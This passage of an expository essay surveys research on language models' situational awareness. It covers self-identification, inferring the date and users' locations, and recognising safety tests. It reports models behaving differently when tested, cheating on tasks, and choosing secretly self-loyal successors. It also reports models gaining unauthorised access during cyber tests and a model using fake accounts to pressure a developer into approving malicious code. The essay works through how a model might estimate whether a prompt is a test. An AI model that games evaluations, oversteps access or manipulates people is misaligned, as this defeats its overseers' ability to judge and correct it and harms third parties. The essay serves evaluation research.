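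Perhaps training just made the label behave like the word "Paris", since the model could already estimate distances from Paris. One of the failures fits this explanation. When the unnamed city was Ankara, the model identified it as Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby cities in Turkey. The model could also tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. A little-known model could make the same kind of mistake and identify itself as the more famous ChatGPT, if everything it has learned about its own behaviour also fits ChatGPT.

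The model seems to have made the inference during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been trained on them and asked for an immediate answer, it did no better than the baseline. Removing the labels also made learning harder. In another task, the model saw numbers produced by one of two arithmetic rules, without names for the rules. It identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. Evidence about a model's own nature may likewise lack a label connecting it to the model.

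### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024 to measure several of these abilities together. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes its tasks, which ask a model to:

- report facts about itself, such as its training data and limitations
- recognise text it has written
- identify the setting in which it is running
- follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is

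Text about earlier models could help most with the first task. That text can't show a new model its own writing style, and the setting depends on the prompt. A single total is therefore weak evidence of how much of the knowledge came from text.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model from the LFM family scored 42.4 per cent on the tasks that the researchers counted as valid. After various kinds of further training, it scored between 39.4 and 41.5 per cent. These figures cover only part of the benchmark and don't indicate how today's leading models would do.

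SAD scores also correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt that SAD measures situational awareness specifically. But one would expect some correlation if models learn about AI from text the same way they learn chemistry or law. To separate situational awareness from general knowledge about AI, researchers would need questions whose answers are true of the model being tested and false of other well-known models.

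### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's text. For two others, they added documents (about 1 per cent of the total) in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either badly or well.

They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 choices between two actions. In one, it could make its successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second:

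| Text about AI in training | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Usual amount, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to questions that no added document covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Guessing between two options gives 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent may reflect confusion more than a preference for bad behaviour. The second set shows no change. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter also removed stories about evil non-human characters, so the improvement may not come from removing discussion of real AI systems.

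The models still differed after Tice and colleagues trained them to be helpful and safe assistants. Even when the prompt also included an instruction to behave well, the model first trained on the usual text chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one first trained on good examples. But the model first trained on bad examples now did better than the one trained on the usual text, so training on text about misbehaviour may make misbehaviour easier to remove later.

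Baines and colleagues found that such effects can be fragile. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher chooses a ship for a trading run. They trained a model on documents about dispatchers that follow a charter of rules, then on 8,192 sample decisions in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent when, in 164 of the samples, the dispatcher chose profit over the charter.

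Yet the model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before. As with the fictitious chatbots, it could recite a description without acting on it. Two of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but in none of the sample decisions. Reading the documents raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without giving examples of a dispatcher following them.

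Whether a model accepts a claim in such documents depends mostly on how often and how consistently they state it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions making a claim mattered much less. Berglund and colleagues had found that models can learn to trust the more reliable of two invented news sources, but the training data showed which source was usually right. Without such evidence, a rumour about a model, repeated on many websites, could outweigh a single accurate statement in the developer's documentation.

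### Text, deliberate training and the prompt

A chatbot that correctly says it is Claude may have got this from its system prompt, the instructions that developers usually put at the start of each conversation and that users don't normally see. According to Chatbox AI, which makes an application for using various models, Anthropic's system prompt begins "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic." Chatbox AI argues that such prompts are the only reliable source of a model's identity.

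That goes too far. Bai and colleagues tested models through a programming interface, which normally leaves out the prompt used in the developer's own chat application, and most still named the right model family. Li and colleagues attribute this knowledge to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a particular product. They say that without fine-tuning, a model falls back on the names in its original training text.

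Models also seem to give up facts from a prompt more easily than facts learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared invented facts given in the prompt with invented facts learned from thousands of training documents. Even after special training to accept facts from the prompt, models gave those facts up more readily than the learned ones when someone argued against them. If a model's name behaves like these facts, it should be easier to argue a model out of a name that appears only in the prompt than one learned in training.

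General text and deliberate training are also becoming harder to tell apart. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method for adding examples of the desired assistant to the text a model is trained on from the start. *Social Priors* (2026) lists studies in which researchers used invented documents to teach models about their own training and the programs that grade them. A model can therefore learn about itself from what looks like an ordinary article but was written for that purpose.

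To find out what general text taught a model about itself, researchers would have to question it without a system prompt, before its training as an assistant, and check that nobody had deliberately added documents about it to its training data. They can do this with the models that Tice and colleagues released together with their training data, but not with most commercial models, because the developers publish neither the training text nor the early versions.

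## Working out the present date, place and use from a prompt

A model that has learned its own name still has to work out when it is running, who is writing to it and why. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) illustrates the difficulty with a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor. He followed the trail around the aisles, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

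He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". As with Brad Pitt and the medicine, learning the person's name wouldn't have been enough.

Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". He imagines two lost campers who agree about everything in their guidebook but disagree about where they are. A language model's training text is like the guidebook. Two copies of a model, one helping a customer and the other taking a safety test, have learned the same things, so only the input each receives while running can indicate which situation it is in.

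Some philosophers deny that words like "I" and "now" are special in this way, but Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some of these words are. The point about the two copies holds either way.

The prompt therefore has to supply information about the present date, place and use, just as a few known cities are needed to orient a map with no north marked. Training still helps a model interpret the clues in a prompt. It also narrows the date, because the present can't be earlier than the newest training text.

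### Where the training data end

Writers use the past tense for years gone by and the future tense for years to come, so a collection of text contains clues to its date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked for these clues in 13 base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants. They gave each model openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They took the first year for which the second group was more likely as the model's current year. On average, it was within about ten months of the end of the training data.

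Simple counts gave similar results. The researchers counted which verb tenses appeared in the same sentence as each year in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model trained in two stages. The counts switched from past to present or future at 2017 in the first stage's text and at 2023 in the second's. The smaller OLMo 2 model switched at 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. So co-occurrence can give a rough date for the text, as well as the order of the years.

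Asking for the year directly gave different results. The base versions of OLMo 2 gave answers averaging between 2011 and 2016, depending on the version. After further training on example conversations, they answered 2023 every time. When a system prompt stated another year, models repeated it 94.6 per cent of the time but changed tense to match in only 1.7 per cent of cases. A model could therefore correctly say that it is 2030 and still write about 2027 as the future.

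Models can also be wrong about when their own training data end. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the date when their answers suddenly got worse:

| Model | End date the model gave | End date the developer gave | Date when answers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
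| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Both models placed the end of their data too early. They may have picked up the date from text about earlier chatbots, or their developers may have trained them to be cautious about recent events. The training data may also contain less recent text than the official end date suggests.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages and checked which month's versions each model predicted best. The training text for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting versions from around mid-2019. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia pages in its training text were versions from before 2023. One reason is that even recent mass downloads of the web include many old pages. Another is that programs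 for removing duplicates miss copies with small differences, so older versions often appear several times.

*New York Times* articles, which seldom change after publication, didn't show this lag. Models trained on text up to early 2020 began to do worse on articles from about that time. But even news is thin for the last few months, because people keep writing about an event for years. Text collected in June contains only a few weeks of writing about what happened in May. A model that judges when its data ends by where its knowledge becomes sparse will tend to guess too early a date.

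### From the end of the data to the present

A model that knew exactly when its data ended would still have to estimate how long ago that was. By Pęzik and colleagues' dates, xAI released Grok-4 about nine months after the stated end of its data, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 about four months after the stated end of its data. People then use a model for months or years.

Here is how a model could estimate the date without any clue in the prompt. All the figures are assumptions:

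| Step | Time added | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge seems to run out | | End of December 2024 |
| Allow for sparse text about the last months | 3 months | End of March 2025 |
| Allow for the delay before release | 6 months | End of September 2025 |
| Go to the middle of a year of steady use | 6 months | End of March 2026 |

Three of the twelve months of use are in 2025 and nine in 2026, so the model should give 2026 a probability of 75 per cent, even though its knowledge seems to stop at the end of 2024. If people used it steadily for two years instead, 2026 would still be the most likely year, but 2027 would be three times as likely as 2025.

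A single remark in the prompt can replace most of this guesswork. Suppose a user mentions that the Winter Olympics in Milan ended last week. The organisers announced the dates years ahead, so a model could have learned from older text that the Games would end on 22 February 2026. It can then place the conversation around the start of March. In a similar example from Perry, a professor knows all along that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he realises that it is noon now. The remark could also mislead the model, for example if the user had pasted in an old email.

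### Who is writing, and from where

For a language model, "here" could mean the location of the computers running it or the location of the user, which may be on different continents. An ordinary prompt contains no information about where the computers are. For most purposes, such as recommending a plumber or explaining a tax rule, the user's location is the one that matters.

The word associations that let a probe estimate a city's longitude can also let a model infer a user's location from their words. For example, a user might write "learnt", complain about the December heat and mention taking a tram to work. None of these clues identifies a city by itself. British spelling fits many countries, but a hot December rules out most of the northern hemisphere, and within Australia the tram suggests Melbourne.

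Staab, Vero and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) studied how well language models infer personal attributes from text in the prompt. They conclude that models can do this at a scale that wasn't possible before, and warn that a chatbot could draw out personal information through questions that seem harmless. Neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training gave effective protection.

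Removing names and addresses probably fails because other words preserve the information, just as they preserved the order of the months after the direct links between months were erased. Location, age and occupation affect which ordinary words a person uses, and removing all those words would leave little of the text.

Inferring a trait, such as where an author lives, is different from identifying the author. Millions of people live in Melbourne and write about it, so a model can learn what their writing has in common. To recognise one person's style, it would need to have read a lot of that person's writing under their name. The ten models that Bai and colleagues tested couldn't recognise even their own writing.

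Inferences about users can also be systematically wrong. A model that relies on typical associations will do worst with people who are unusual for their group, such as an Australian who has moved to Norway and still writes as she did at home.

### The chance that a prompt is a test

Developers and outside researchers test models with prompts that often imitate real use. Suppose that 1 prompt in 20 is a test, and that a certain cue, such as a company that doesn't exist, is ten times as likely in tests as in real use. For 2,000 prompts, the counts might be:

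| | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100 | 1,900 |
| With the cue | 50 | 95 |
| Without the cue | 50 | 1,805 |

Of the 145 prompts with the cue, 50 are tests, or about 34 per cent. Although the cue is much more common in tests, most prompts that contain it come from real users, because prompts from real users far outnumber tests.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds of a test start at 1 to 19, and the cue raises them to 10 to 19. A second cue of the same strength would raise them to 100 to 19, a probability of 84 per cent, if it were independent of the first. But an invented company and an oddly tidy set of files may both come from the same template, in which case the second cue adds little evidence.

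The starting odds matter just as much. Before release, when a model has few real users, half of its prompts might be tests, and a single cue would then raise the chance that a prompt is a test to 91 per cent. A model can't observe the share of tests from inside one conversation, so it has to rely on what it learned in training, where text about AI testing may be more common than testing is in practice.

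Test designers can't remove every cue that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates cues in the task from cues in the environment, such as the files and tools a model finds. Designers can remove the environmental cues by imitating real environments more closely. But many dangerous behaviours could occur only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

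### How well models recognise tests

In an early example from 2024, researchers tested whether Claude 3 Opus could find an out-of-place sentence they had hidden in a long text. Its answer included a guess that someone had put the sentence there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that Needham and colleagues built in 2025, in which nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task.

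A model with a score of 0.83 might flag 75 per cent of tests and 25 per cent of real conversations. If 1 prompt in 20 were a test, only about 14 per cent of the prompts it flagged would be tests, so the score doesn't measure how often a model's flags are correct. The wording of the question also affects the score. *EvalDetectBench* found that using the same wording for every model family could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08.

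Models may also encode whether they are being tested or deployed, even when nobody asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes on six open models separated test prompts from deployment prompts, with scores above 0.7 in each model's best layer. As with probes for latitude, this doesn't show that the models use the information. The probes may also have relied on differences in topic or style between the two sets of prompts.

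In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt described a real deployment still gave a probability of 15 to 55 per cent that they were in a test. The paper treats this as surprisingly high, but the prompts came from an experiment, so the models were in fact being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on pre-release tests of recent models. In 96 per cent of the episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

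That figure shows how readily the possibility comes up in the model's reasoning, at least in that test. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test or acted differently as a result. Because every episode was a test, the figure also can't show how often the model would raise the question with real users. If it did so in 48 per cent of real conversations, it would consider the question only twice as often in tests. If 1 prompt in 20 were a test, an observer who saw the model consider the question could then put the chance of a test at only about 10 per cent.

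### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Safety tests are useful only if they predict what a model will do elsewhere. A model might break a rule in 2 per cent of the conversations it classifies as tests and 10 per cent of the rest. If it classified 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real conversations as tests, researchers would see it break the rule in 2.8 per cent of tests, but it would do so in 9.2 per cent of real conversations. If it broke the rule equally often in both cases, its classifications wouldn't distort the result.

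*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and behaving differently in one as separate questions. The evidence on whether models behave differently is mixed, and when they do, they don't always look safer.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model may therefore do badly in a test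 because it misunderstands what the researchers want, for example by treating a warning as a puzzle to get around.

A small experiment with a newer model found a large effect in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models were known to cheat and added a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line revealed that the task was a test and also hinted at the test's purpose.

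Anthropic looks for such effects inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Mythos 5.2, which found signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. This measure is stricter than the one behind AISI's 96 per cent, which counts every episode in which the model considered that it might be in a test. However, cheema objects that the report gives little information on whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that, readers can't tell which way to correct the test results.

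One response is to rely less on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and real use alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of imitation, but it can reveal a dangerous behaviour only after a real situation has triggered it.

### When the model gets its situation wrong

A prompt that gives a model false information about its situation can be worse than one that gives none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Even with perfect general knowledge of networks,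 they would still have started from a false statement about where they were.

A model can also reach a false conclusion on its own. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code.

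Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But a mistake about its situation can't fully explain its behaviour, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence against a model even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

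Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested.
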